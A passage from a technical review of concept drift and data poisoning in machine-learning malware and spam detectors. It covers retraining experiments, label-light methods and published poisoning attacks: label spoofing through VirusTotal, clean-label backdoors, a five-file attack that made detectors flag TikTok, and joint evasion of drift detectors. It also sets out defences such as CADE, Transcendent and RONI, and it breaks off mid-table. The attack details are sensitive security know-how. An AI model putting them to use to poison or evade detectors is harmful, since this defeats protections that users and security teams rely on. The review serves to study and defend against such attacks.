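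| When a statistical test finds that two batches differ (maximum mean discrepancy) | 93.8% | 69% | 31 |

All three drift detectors preserved most of the gain from constant retraining with well under half of the retrainings. The boundary method was slightly more accurate than the other two and by far the fastest to run. The statistical test depended least on its settings. The clustering method avoided the fewest retrainings and took the longest to run.

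The design makes the size of the benefit uncertain. The researchers tried 100 configurations for each model and kept the one that did best on the test files from the same batch as its training files. They call the result an upper bound on performance and argue that the comparison is still fair because they treated all the models alike. But this method favours retraining, because a constantly retrained model had a configuration chosen to suit every test, while the model they never retrained had one chosen only for the first test. They also picked the drift detectors' settings after seeing the results, which a working team cannot do.

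The design also hides some of the decay, because the same 20 comparison files made up half of every test. If the network that was never retrained classified all of those files correctly, its 82.5% average would mean only 65% accuracy on the changing family.

None of the experiments included harmless files, so they measure how well the models distinguish two kinds of malware, not how many harmless apps they would block. The models also received correct labels for the newest 30 files at once. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a change in the files themselves, visible without labels, can be a useful signal of when to retrain. A team would still need labels to retrain.

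### Slowing decay with few or no new labels

Three systems from 2026 reduce the need for labels. SEED makes better use of a few labels, FARM builds new categories from small groups of similar files, and Trident relies on evidence that malware authors find harder to change.

*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that learns by placing files of the same kind close together and files of different kinds far apart. That method needs many labels, and its area under time on BODMAS fell from 0.795 with full labels to 0.613 with partial ones. SEED instead pairs each unlabelled file with a similar labelled one and trains the detector to represent the two alike. For later months, it selects the least familiar files for an analyst to label. With labels for 20% of the initial training files, it reached 0.810 on BODMAS. On a collection of Android apps it reached 0.855,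 compared with 0.780 for the earlier method on partial labels and 0.879 on full ones. The paper calculates these areas from a monthly score other than F1, so they are not comparable with the figures for Drebin.

FARM sorts malware into families and does not separate it from harmless files. Guldemir and colleagues trained it on eight Windows families and tested it on later variants of the same eight. Its accuracy fell from 97% on the original versions to 81% on the later ones. It recognised every later sample of two families but only 49% of another, upatre, so an average rate of drift would be a poor guide to any of these three families.

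FARM sets aside any file that is far from every known family. Once ten or more such files form a tight group, it treats their average as the centre of a new family. With a few labelled examples of each new family, this gave an average F1 score of 0.85, which rose to 0.94 after full retraining. But FARM flagged only 20% of the samples of one new family, vobfus, as unfamiliar. Guldemir and colleagues attribute this to vobfus's resemblance to two families in the training data that it often installs. FARM also collects files for full retraining based on its own classifications, without a person checking each one, so like ADAPT it can reinforce its own mistakes.

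Trident comes closest to keeping its accuracy without updates. Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, reports of what 4,307 malicious files from the training period did when run in an isolated environment. The model wrote 13,998 detection rules, each describing a suspicious behaviour. The researchers tested the rules on 7,006 harmless files and discarded any that flagged a file or failed to work properly, which left 8,648. Trident then takes a majority vote of the rules, the unchanged decision trees and the language model's own reading of the report. Its F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the test year. It caught an average of 96.4% of the malware over the year, slightly more than the decision trees did with monthly retraining.

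Testing the rules on harmless files was essential. On its own, the language model caught 96.2% of the sampled malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. If 10% of files were malicious, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

Other detectors trained on the same behaviour reports also lost accuracy in the second half of the year, so the reports alone do not explain Trident's stability. Saul and colleagues suggest that the language model helps because its background knowledge of normal program behaviour keeps it from treating coincidences as signs of malice. That knowledge may also cover the test malware, which was new to the decision trees, because Gemini's training data run to January 2025, more than four years past the last test file. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that training data must be older than test data.

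Saul and colleagues tested for memorisation by collecting malware that first appeared in 2026. Rules written from 4,307 of these files caught 93.9% of another 589, about the same share as on BODMAS, so memorisation is unlikely to explain why the rules catch malware. But Saul and colleagues describe no split by date within the 2026 files, so the test does not show how well such rules would keep their accuracy over time. They also had no new harmless files for measuring false alarms. Trident is also harder to use in practice because every file needs a behaviour report, which can take five minutes or more to produce, and some malware hides its behaviour when it detects an isolated environment.

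### Why recent data alone is not enough

A model updated only on the newest files may become less accurate on older ones. Each update changes the model's parameters to reduce errors on the files used for that update. If those files include no examples of an old malware family, the update doesn't penalise changes that make the model miss that family. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

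Amalapuram and colleagues point out that old malware families persist, reuse code and reappear in altered form. In the BODMAS test, 85% of the malware in the last month belonged to families already present a year earlier. Teams usually address this with replay, which means storing old examples and mixing some of them into every update. Amalapuram and colleagues cite an earlier study of three malware collections in which replaying part of the old data improved classification.

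The gains from monthly labelling described above do not show that a team can discard its old data. Pendlebury and colleagues and Saul and colleagues both kept the old examples and added new files to them. The August 2026 experiments did train each model on a single batch, but they tested it only on that batch and later ones, so they would not have shown whether it failed to detect older variants. This qualifies drift theory's advice to use a short window, since a file's age is an imperfect measure of its value.

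Replay also prolongs the effect of labelling mistakes, because a wrongly labelled file in the store can be used in one update after another. SEED therefore adds new files to its store only after a fixed delay, which gives their labels time to settle. Amalapuram and colleagues report that this limits the spread of wrong labels. The detector can still learn from a new file immediately, so the delay protects the store more than it protects the current detector.

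### Hindsight, doubtful dates and honest data

Time-ordered tests use files in the order they appeared, but usually with labels that became available only later. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their collection in December 2016 so that the antivirus verdicts would have about a year to stabilise. This makes the final scores more reliable, but their retraining experiments used the settled labels as if analysts had known them at the end of each month. A team that relied on antivirus engines would have had to wait for the verdicts to settle or accept more labelling errors, so it would have gained less from retraining. Analysts could have supplied labels sooner, which is another reason the results for small samples are more useful than the result for labelling everything.

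The tests also left out the roughly 13% of apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged. A detector in real use has to judge these apps too, and they are probably the hardest. The reported scores may therefore be too high for both new and old detectors, and the tests cannot show whether the excluded apps drift faster than the rest.

Collection methods can also create apparent drift. The service that supplied the apps gathered fewer of them in the last months of 2016, and Pendlebury and colleagues attribute part of the drop in scores then to the smaller number. However, they had checked the dates of about 25,000 apps against VirusTotal's records of when it first saw them, and the two matched. The dates in the August 2026 experiments are less reliable. Those experiments used the latest modification date recorded for each file and accepted any year from 2000 to 2025. The oldest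 file in one family is dated January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale. If many dates are wrong, the batches mix old files with new ones, and a drift detector may react to the mixture.

Results for Android do not transfer directly to Windows. Kan and colleagues found less pronounced drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps, and the BODMAS results also suggest this. Malware made up more than half of the BODMAS files that Saul and colleagues used and only a tenth of the Android apps, which would normally make the scores hard to compare, but the difference matters little here. With their average recall and false alarm rate, the unchanged decision trees would still score about 0.96 if only 10% of files were malicious. The two tests also differ in features, labels and period, so they cannot show that Windows malware itself changes more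 slowly.

The most important assumption for choosing between vetted and current data is that no attacker has manipulated the new data. Pendlebury and colleagues describe attacks on a detector as an "artificially induced worst-case concept drift" and leave them aside. None of the experiments described here included deliberately poisoned files in an update. Retraining therefore raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.82 on data that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had tried to corrupt. A small labelling budget also gives each new file more influence. Labelling 709 apps in two years works out to about 30 a month, so an attacker who got three files into that selection would supply a tenth of the month's new training data.

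## Experiments that poison detectors through their updates

To measure what the time-ordered tests left out, researchers have put hostile examples into the data that a detector would learn from at its next update. Making a malware detector worse overall usually takes many hostile examples, and its operator would probably notice, but causing one chosen mistake can take very few and leave the usual scores unchanged.

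### A spam filter that learns from the mail it receives

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter every week or so on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker could write the text of messages but not their headers, and every attack message entered the training data labelled as spam. Because that label was correct, the attack was what later became known as clean-label poisoning.

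SpamBayes gives each word a score. If s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do, then, apart from an adjustment for rare words,

score = s / (s + h).

In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in 20 of the spam messages and 60 of the legitimate ones would have a score of 0.25, which counts in favour of a message. If an attacker sent 101 messages that all contained the word, its score would rise to 0.66, which counts against a message. The score of a common word, found in 500 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages, would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. But most words in a language are rare, so a message that contains a whole dictionary changes the scores of tens of thousands of words at once.

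With 101 such messages, 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. It caught spam about as well as before. Users would easily notice the loss of legitimate mail, which suits a spammer who wants them to switch the filter off.

Measured by words instead of messages, the attack was much larger than 1%. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the honest messages combined, so at 1% they would still have supplied about three quarters of the words. An operator who counted words would have seen the attack easily.

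A more selective attack was harder to notice. Suppose a company wants to stop a customer from reading a competitor's bid. It sends the customer spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 legitimate messages, adding 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000 each time. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. One missing bid would barely change an accuracy score averaged over thousands of messages, and the customer might never know it was sent.

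Nelson and colleagues assumed weekly retraining but did not simulate it. They trained the filter on a mixture of honest and hostile mail and tested it on other messages from the same shuffled collection, so the experiment measures the damage from one poisoned update but not how long it lasts. On the SpamBayes mailing list, one reader suggested adopting a defence from their paper that checks how each message would affect the filter before training on it. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

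### Poisoning that looks like growing traffic

An attacker who can wait several weeks can poison a detector without a sudden flood of strange messages. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for backbone networks, the large networks that carry traffic between internet providers. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of measurements. One pattern might be that many links become busier together in the morning. The detector raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from these patterns.

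The attacker in this research plans to flood a target with traffic and knows what kind of detector the network uses. Before the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic along the same route. When the operator retrains the detector, it learns to treat the variation on that route as normal, so the flood stands out less.

In the team's tests, the detector normally missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Attackers who could see how much traffic was entering the network at the start of the route did better than those who added traffic blindly. When the attacker instead raised the volume by 5% each week, a flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks. Having the detector use more patterns did not protect it.

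The three-week attack would look to an operator like a route gaining customers. Each retrained detector compares new traffic with a model of normal traffic that already includes last week's poison, so it measures only the latest 5% increase. A detector trained before the attack would show the total rise of about 16%. But legitimate growth at the same rate would produce the same rise, so the older detector can detect the change but can't identify its cause.

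The mathematics of drift leads to the same difficulty. Korycki and Krawczyk describe incremental drift as a gradual change of mixture. If D₀ is the old distribution of the data and D₁ the new one, then example number j comes from

(1 − α_j) · D₀ + α_j · D₁,

where α_j rises from 0 to 1 during the drift. Now suppose the honest data do not change, but an attacker supplies a slowly growing share v_j of the examples. Each example then comes from

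(1 − v_j) · honest data + v_j · poison.

The two formulas have the same form. While the shares are small, a test based only on the examples cannot tell the two cases apart without an assumption about what poison looks like. The operator needs other information, such as who sent the data or whether a careful check confirms the labels.

Korycki and Krawczyk use the term "adversarial concept drift" for malicious data that imitates a real change. They distinguish attacks that corrupt individual examples from attacks that imitate an entire new pattern in the data. Random noise differs from both because nobody chooses it to push the model in a particular direction.

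Common drift detectors have the same weakness as the self-adjusting window discussed earlier. Many issue a warning when data begin to change. The system then stores recent examples and, if the change continues, trains a new model on those alone. An attacker who stages the change could therefore supply much of the new model's training data. An attacker could also send familiar examples during a real change to keep the detector's measurements below the threshold and delay the new model.

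Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector, a small neural network that learns to compress recent examples and reconstruct them. If reconstruction becomes less accurate, the data have probably changed. They designed its training to limit the influence of corrupted examples, and they report that it remained effective when they poisoned data streams, including streams with few labels. Such a method can succeed when poisoned examples differ from a genuine trend, but a patient attacker would try to make them resemble one.

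### Getting scanners to mislabel harmless apps

Attackers can rarely edit a company's training database. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that they can more easily add new examples, for instance through honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attacks.

This makes some label-flipping experiments hard to apply to real updates. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) swapped the labels of 10% and then 20% of the malicious and harmless files used to train eight types of malware detector. They chose the files without using knowledge of the models and treat the experiment as evidence that even an uninformed attacker can do harm. But to do the same, an outsider would have to change the verdicts on thousands of other people's files.

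Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, found a way for an outsider to obtain false labels without touching the database, which they call label spoofing. They took harmless Android apps and added a tiny file that antivirus engines recognise as malware. The file did not make the apps behave maliciously, and it lay in a part of the app that three well-known sets of detection features ignore, so each altered app looked the same as the original to a detector using those features.

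The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one, well above the five detections that many researchers require to count a file as malicious. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the added file, and no engine flagged any of them. The false verdicts therefore came from the added file. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request. This kept the apps out of other people's data, but it also left no evidence of whether the verdicts would have changed over time. Waiting for labels to settle might not help, since the engines had correctly recognised something they were built to find.

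Lan and colleagues simulated the effect on training instead of uploading more files. They took about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, and relabelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malicious. The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless apps. Drebin and MaMaDroid are the feature sets from the time-ordered tests, and MalScan's features describe which functions are most central in an app's code.

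| Detector | No poison | 1% of training apps poisoned | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin features, linear model | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Drebin features, boosted decision trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Drebin features, neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| MaMaDroid features, random forest | 85.8% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
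| MalScan features, random forest | 88.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

With 1% poison, no detector in the table lost more than two percentage points, which is too little to support Lan and colleagues' claim that this amount can disable a detector. Under a stricter limit of 0.1% false alarms, the neural network's detection rate fell from 55% to 43%, but its results varied by about 13 points between runs even without poison. The type of model made a large difference at 20% poison, where the neural network lost 44 points and the boosted trees, which many malware detectors use, lost five.

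An operator would notice the larger losses only by testing on files with reliable labels. If the shared scanners also labeled the test files, those files could include spoofed apps, and the detector would be scored as correct when it repeated the scanners' mistakes.

Lan and colleagues got malware detectors to flag the genuine TikTok app by adding five poisoned examples, which made up 0.015% of the training data. The examples were slight variants of TikTok's numerical features, labelled malicious. With 1% false alarms allowed, the linear model, the boosted trees and both random forests flagged the app in every run, and the neural network flagged it in 80% of runs. The detectors caught about as much of the other malware as before, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown nothing unusual.

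The stricter limit of 0.1% false alarms changed this result. The linear model never flagged TikTok, even after training on 1,000 variants. The boosted trees didn't flag it after five variants but did in half of the runs after 50. The two random forests remained vulnerable, flagging it in 80% to 90% of runs after five variants.

TikTok was the only target, and an antivirus company could easily protect such a famous app by approving anything with its developer's digital signature. The small firm with the backup tool would be less likely to be on a list of approved developers. Lan and colleagues also tried removing training examples whose labels differed from those of similar examples. With 1% false alarms allowed, this did little to protect TikTok, because the poisoned variants were similar to one another and all had the same false label. The filtering also harmed clean models. In the worst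 case, under the stricter false-alarm limit, the MalScan detector's detection rate fell from 67% to 14%.

### Backdoors made from correctly labelled files

Better labels would stop label spoofing but not clean-label poisoning. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), Severi and colleagues were among the first to plant clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers, in work published in 2021. They chose a pattern of features using tools that explain a model's decisions, then placed it in harmless files so that a model trained on those files would associate the pattern with harmless software.

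The pattern must not stop the malware from working, which limits the attacker's choices. In the Windows file dataset used to test this attack, an attacker could directly change only 35 of 2,351 features, and only 17 of those without affecting others. When Yang, Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with 4% of the training files poisoned, a tool that inspects trained models could usually tell poisoned models from clean ones, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

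Yang, Chen and colleagues reasoned that a criminal has no reason to protect other criminals' malware, and that a backdoor that protects only one malware family would leave fewer traces in the model. Their attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, searches for a pattern that works only alongside features that the attacker's own programs already share. They tested it on 149,534 Android apps. The poisoned apps, about 100 or 0.1% of the training set, were harmless and correctly labeled.

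For ten malware families, adding the pattern let between 74% and 98% of the malware that a clean model would have caught pass as benign. For some families, the backdoor was less selective than intended, and in the worst case it also worked for 66% of other criminals' malware. The poisoned models still scored about the same as the clean model on ordinary files, with F1 scores of 0.923 to 0.928 against 0.926. The inspection tool did little better than chance on the families it was tried on.

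These results assume an attacker who has all the training data and the same type of model as the defender. Yang, Chen and colleagues then relaxed these assumptions for three families. They also restricted the pattern to code they could take from working apps, and counted the unwanted features that came with that code.

| Attacker's situation | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
|---|---|---|---|
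| All training data, same model | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| Only 10% of the training data | 95% | 75% | 49% |
| Smaller model than the defender's | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Pattern built from real code | 93% | 79% | 92% |

The percentages are the shares of the attacker's malware that passed as benign. Missing data hurt the attacker far more than a wrong guess about the model's size. The share for Tencentprotect recovered to 91% when the attacker had 20% of the data. An attacker could plausibly gather that much when researchers publish their collections, but might find it hard to do so when a company trains on its customers' files.

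### How realistic the experiments are

Most of these attackers knew which features the detector used. That assumption is reasonable for academic systems such as Drebin, whose features are public, but an antivirus company can keep its features secret. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) cites earlier research that found such knowledge important for both poisoning and evasion. An attacker who spoofs labels to cause general damage needs to know less, only what shared scanners will flag and which parts of an app the detector is likely to ignore.

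The number of files an attacker must upload is another obstacle. Suppose a company trains each month on a random 300,000 of the roughly 60 million files that VirusTotal receives. An attacker who wants poison to make up 0.1% of that training set, as in the Jigsaw Puzzle experiments, needs 300 poisoned files in it and must upload about 60,000, or 2,000 a day. If five files in the training set are enough to make a detector block a particular app, the attacker needs about 1,000 uploads. If the number of files required grows with the size of the training set, the attacker needs about 9,000 uploads. Lan and colleagues used one size of training set for this attack, so their results don't show which estimate is closer.

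How a company selects files also affects how many of an attacker's files enter the training data. Removing near-copies, as was done for EMBER2024, would probably eliminate many of the TikTok variants. But choosing the most unusual files for analysts to label could make an attacker's files more likely to be selected than other files.

Even an attacker who could overcome these obstacles might choose evasion over poisoning. Yang, Lie and Papernot compared the two on the BODMAS collection of Windows files and on Android apps. Their attacker knew 10% of the original training data, used it to build a substitute model, and used that model to design one disguise for all malware. The researchers measured how often disguised malware passed as benign. They then put the same disguise into harmless files, added those files to the training set with correct labels, retrained the model and measured again.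 These poisoned files made up roughly 3% of the Windows training set and 5% of the Android one.

| Disguise | Evasion only | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, changes of up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, up to 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows, up to 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Android, up to 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, up to 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |
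| Android, up to 500 features | 98.9% | 100.0% |

Poisoning helped when the attacker could make only small changes to the malware. With larger changes, evasion alone worked almost every time, so the attacker would have gained very little by uploading a thousand or more files and waiting for the model to be retrained. With a different substitute model, poisoning sometimes made the attack less successful. On the Windows files, at the 0.5 limit, the success rate fell from 92.5% to 84.7%.

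The comparison comes from a short workshop paper, and its attacks were not tuned to get the most from poisoning. Its newer tests still support the findings on clean-label backdoors, but they also suggest that a criminal who only wants malware to get through often has an easier option than poisoning. The figures cover attacks on the classifier alone. The effects of poisoning are harder to predict when the files must also get past a drift detector.

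An attacker who wants a detector to block someone else's harmless file cannot alter that file, so the attacker has to change what the detector has learned instead of using evasion. For example, a company cannot alter a competitor's bid, nor can an attacker alter the copy of TikTok that users download from the official store. False alarms against chosen targets are therefore a more plausible reason to poison a detector than the usual focus on missed malware suggests.

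The malware experiments also don't show how long poison would last, because they measured each model after a single round of training. Yang, Chen and colleagues deliberately ignored the dates of their apps so that changes in software would not affect the results. When their training set included two thirds of the attacker's malware family with correct labels, the backdoor survived, and between 88% and nearly 100% of the malware carrying the pattern still got past the detector. However, those training samples did not contain the pattern. Once analysts catch malware that does and add it to the next update as malicious, the training data contains direct evidence against the backdoor. None of these studies tested how many such samples it would take to remove it.

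## Experiments on screening new data before training

In most of the poisoning experiments above, hostile files entered the training set with only their labels checked. A team can instead screen new files and train only on some of them, chosen by how unusual they are, what analysts conclude about them, how they change the model, or whether their labels have settled. Screening is difficult because the files most useful for training a model on new threats also look the most suspicious.

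### Two measures of how unusual a file is

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, built a drift detector that compares new files with the centre of each class. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features from that list. Training also pushes harmless and malicious files apart in the compressed form. The centre of a class is the average of its compressed training files, and a new file gets a score for each class:

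score = |distance from the centre − median distance of the training files| / scale.

The scale depends on the training files' own distances. The method uses each file's lowest score, so a file counts as unusual only if it fits neither class.

Suppose the autoencoder reduces each file to a single number. Harmless training files cluster around 0 and malware around 10. For each class, the median distance is 1 and the scale is 0.5. The team flags files that score above 3.5 for both classes. A file at 1.5 scores 1 for the harmless class and passes. A file at 5.2 lies 4.8 from the malware centre and 5.2 from the harmless one, so it scores 7.6 and 8.4, and CADE flags it.

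The code that Yang, Guo and colleagues released targets only drift caused by unseen malware families. It may therefore leave much of the performance loss unaddressed, since known families caused most of the misses in the BODMAS test.

*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presents Transcendent, which uses p-values instead. A file's p-value is the share of training files in its predicted class that fit the class no better than it does. With a linear classifier, the files that fit best are those furthest from the boundary between the classes. If the model classifies a file as malicious, and only 30 of 1,000 malicious training files fit the class no better than that file, its p-value is 0.03. Transcendent rejects predictions whose p-value falls below a threshold for the class.

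In the example, suppose the boundary is at 5. The file at 5.2 counts as malicious, but hardly any training malware lies that close to the boundary, so its p-value is near zero and Transcendent also flags it. The two methods give different results for a file at −4. It is 4 from the harmless centre, so its CADE score is 6 and CADE flags it. But it is 9 from the boundary, further than any harmless training file, so its p-value is 1 and Transcendent accepts it.

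Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. When it kept all its predictions, its area under time was 0.48. On the predictions that Transcendent accepted, the area was between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the version of Transcendent. The best version trained ten classifiers, each on nine tenths of the data, and accepted a prediction only if most of them accepted it. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, fewer than the 80 a day that an average company can reportedly label. Rejecting predictions to which the classifier gave a low probability helped much less, raising the area from 0.46 to 0.53 at best.

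For two of the versions, the classifier's F1 score on the rejected apps was zero, which means it would have caught none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude more broadly that it would have misjudged all the rejected apps. But F1 does not count harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes, so it does not measure how many of those Transcendent rejected needlessly.

### One filter, two very different batches

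When a prediction is rejected, the team must still decide whether to train on the file. Suppose 10,000 files arrive in a month. Sixty belong to a new ransomware family and lie at 5.2. Forty are harmless programs to which an attacker has added a backdoor pattern, and they lie at −4. The rest are ordinary, and for simplicity neither detector flags any of them.

| What the team does | The new family | The poisoned batch |
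|---|---|---|
| Discards what CADE flags | Lost | Kept out |
| Discards what Transcendent flags | Lost | Enters training |
| Discards what CADE flags, after the attacker has weakened the pattern so that the files lie at −2 | Lost | Enters training |
| Has analysts label what CADE flags, then trains on it | Enters as malicious | Enters as harmless |

Discarding everything CADE flags keeps the poison out, but the model learns nothing about the new family. If that family makes up 15% of the next month's malware and the model misses half of it, those misses alone are 7.5% of that month's malware. The second and third rows are worse because the team loses the useful files and keeps the harmful ones.

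Adjusting the threshold does not solve this, because a drift score measures distance from old data and both batches are far from it. If the new family resembled old malware, the model would probably catch it already, and the team would have little need for those sixty files.

### Analysts with a limited budget

Analysts can tell ransomware from harmless programs, so they can keep the new family in the training data. They cannot reject the poisoned batch the same way, because its files really are harmless. They would have to notice that forty unrelated programs share an odd pattern, which is easier if they compare flagged files with one another instead of judging each one alone. Even then, a legitimate packaging tool used by forty developers could produce the same pattern.

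The rule for choosing which files to inspect also matters. If analysts always take the 500 most unusual files, an attacker can upload 1,000 harmless but very unusual files to use up the month's inspections, leaving the new family uninspected. A random sample is harder to manipulate, because an attacker can increase their share of it only by uploading more files. But a random 500 of the 10,000 files would contain, on average, only three of the new family and two of the poisoned batch. A team could split its inspection budget between the two methods to limit what an attacker gains from exploiting either.

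Some systems label new data without analysts. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that Barbero and colleagues tested for comparison, combines five linear models and trains them on its own verdicts. It ignores a model's verdict on files unlike those the model was trained on. This kept performance stable for most of a two-year test, but performance deteriorated in the last four months as wrong verdicts became training labels and produced more wrong verdicts. An attacker could try to start such a loop. *ADAPT*, which also trains a model on its own predictions, notes that such methods may resist random labelling errors but treats defence against targeted poisoning as an open problem.

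### Testing what a file does to the model

Nelson and colleagues, who poisoned the SpamBayes filter, also proposed a defence called "reject on negative impact", or RONI. The team trains a model with and without a candidate example and tests both versions on a trusted set of checked examples:

impact = errors with the candidate − errors without it.

The team leaves out any candidate whose impact exceeds a limit. This worked against messages that contained a whole dictionary, which damaged the classification of ordinary mail. It failed against the messages aimed at one competitor's bid, because the bid had not yet arrived and the trusted set contained nothing like it.

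Backdoors exploit the same gap. If no trusted file carries the attacker's pattern, a backdoor adds no errors on the trusted set and its measured impact is zero. The attack that made detectors flag TikTok would show up only if the trusted set included TikTok, and it would add just one error. In a set of 10,000 files, that would raise the error rate by 0.01 percentage points, which is easily lost in the variation between training runs.

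RONI can also reject honest examples. Suppose adding the backup tool from the first section as a harmless file makes the model miss two old ransomware samples in the trusted set. A strict limit on added errors would exclude the tool, although the model needs such examples to stop blocking legitimate software. The team can reduce this bias by adding recent files to the trusted set, but those files need careful checking and use up the same labelling budget. Testing each file separately is impractical for a large collection, since one file in 300,000 usually changes almost nothing. Testing files in batches makes their effect visible but mixes honest and hostile files.

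### Limiting how many models a file can influence

A team can also accept that some poisoned files will get into the training data, and limit their effect. It splits the training files into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote of the models. Wang and Feizi's temporal aggregation divides files by date, but a team can also divide them by fingerprint, so that the part a file goes into depends only on its contents.

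Suppose a defender splits 300,000 training files into 50 parts of 6,000 and trains one model on each part. If 38 of the 50 models classify a file as malicious, an attacker must change 13 votes to force a tie. Each poisoned training file can affect only one model, so the attacker needs at least 13 of them, whatever they contain. The five files that were enough against TikTok could change at most five votes.

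The guarantee is weaker against larger attacks. Matching the 0.1% share in the Jigsaw Puzzle experiments would take 300 poisoned files, or about six in every part. Each model would then train on the same share of poison as a single model trained on all the data. Splitting also spreads useful new examples thinly. Each model would get about one of the 60 files from the new ransomware family, which may be too few for most of the models to learn it.

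The vote among Transcendent's ten classifiers helps to measure drift but does not protect against poisoned files. That protection requires that the models share no training files. Each of the ten trains on nine tenths of the data, so a single poisoned file reaches nine of them.

### Waiting for labels to settle

Individual antivirus verdicts keep changing, but Zhu and colleagues found that a well-chosen threshold makes the combined label more stable. With a threshold of five engines, a file that 20 engines flag stays labeled malicious if three of them change their verdicts, while a file that exactly five flag is relabeled harmless if one does. New malware often has few detections at first, so the files a team most wants to learn from probably take the longest to get a stable label.

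Many label changes reverse within a day, so a team can remove some of the noise without waiting months by requiring several scans to agree. In *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published their daily scans to help others work out when a label is final.

Waiting also fails if the antivirus engines' labels stay wrong. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports poisoning experiments with files that had such wrong labels. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless files that both the engines and the clean detectors had classified correctly. The poison was meant to make detectors pass the malicious targets and block the harmless ones. Some experiments used labels from Microsoft Defender alone, and others combined 13 engines. With the combined labels, success rates reached at least 90% against five of the eight detectors. Combining engines therefore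 did not prevent the attack, presumably because the same files misled several of them. In the waiting-period formula given earlier, these files count as poison that nobody discovers, so a longer wait does not remove them.

### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

Yang, Lie and Papernot's attacks on Windows and Android classifiers, compared with and without poisoning in the previous section, also had to evade a drift detector. To succeed, disguised malware had to pass as harmless and stay off the detector's list of the most unusual files, which analysts would inspect and block.

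| | Windows (BODMAS) | Android (AndroZoo) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training files, malicious and harmless | 4,741 and 17,565 | 4,542 and 40,947 |
| Files from the later month, malicious and harmless | 2,494 and 3,718 | 406 and 3,697 |
| Share of the later month's files that 500 inspections would cover | 8% | 12% |

As before, the attacker knew 10% of the initial training files and poisoned the new data with correctly labelled harmless files that had the same disguise as the malware. Analysts could inspect 500 files, or 200 in one experiment. Yang, Lie and Papernot averaged their results over 30 runs.

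When the classifier was the only defense, only 100 poisoned files in the Windows training set (about 0.3% of the set after balancing) were needed for 87% to 100% of the disguised malware to get past it, depending on the substitute model. With 500 poisoned files in the Android set, more than 99% got past. These tests used the largest disguises, which also worked well without poison.

Once CADE was added to the classifier, a larger disguise could lower the attacker's success rate against the two together, even without poisoning. On the line of numbers used earlier, a strong disguise may move malware from 10 past the harmless cluster to −8. The classifier then labels the file harmless with high confidence, but CADE flags it because it is 8 away from the harmless centre. Transcendent measures distance from the boundary, so it treats the same file as a typical harmless one. Large disguises designed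 on a substitute classifier therefore did better against Transcendent than against CADE.

More poison could also make the joint attack less successful, both against CADE and against Transcendent when it used CADE's type of autoencoder. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the autoencoder's reconstruction task. To reconstruct the poisoned files, the autoencoder must keep their compressed forms distinguishable, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless files. As the number of poisoned files grows, it learns to place files with the attacker's pattern further from that centre. Disguised malware carries the same pattern, so it also moves away from the centre and looks more unusual.

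Their measurements of distance from the harmless centre only partly support this explanation. The next table compares the smallest and largest amounts of poison, which are 100 and 1,000 files for Windows and 500 and 4,000 for Android. The columns show which kind of substitute model the attacker used to design the disguise.

| Detector's autoencoder | Substitute classifier | Large substitute autoencoder | Small substitute autoencoder |
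|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, compresses to 8 numbers | 1.77 → 1.67 | 1.05 → 1.78 | 1.15 → 2.33 |
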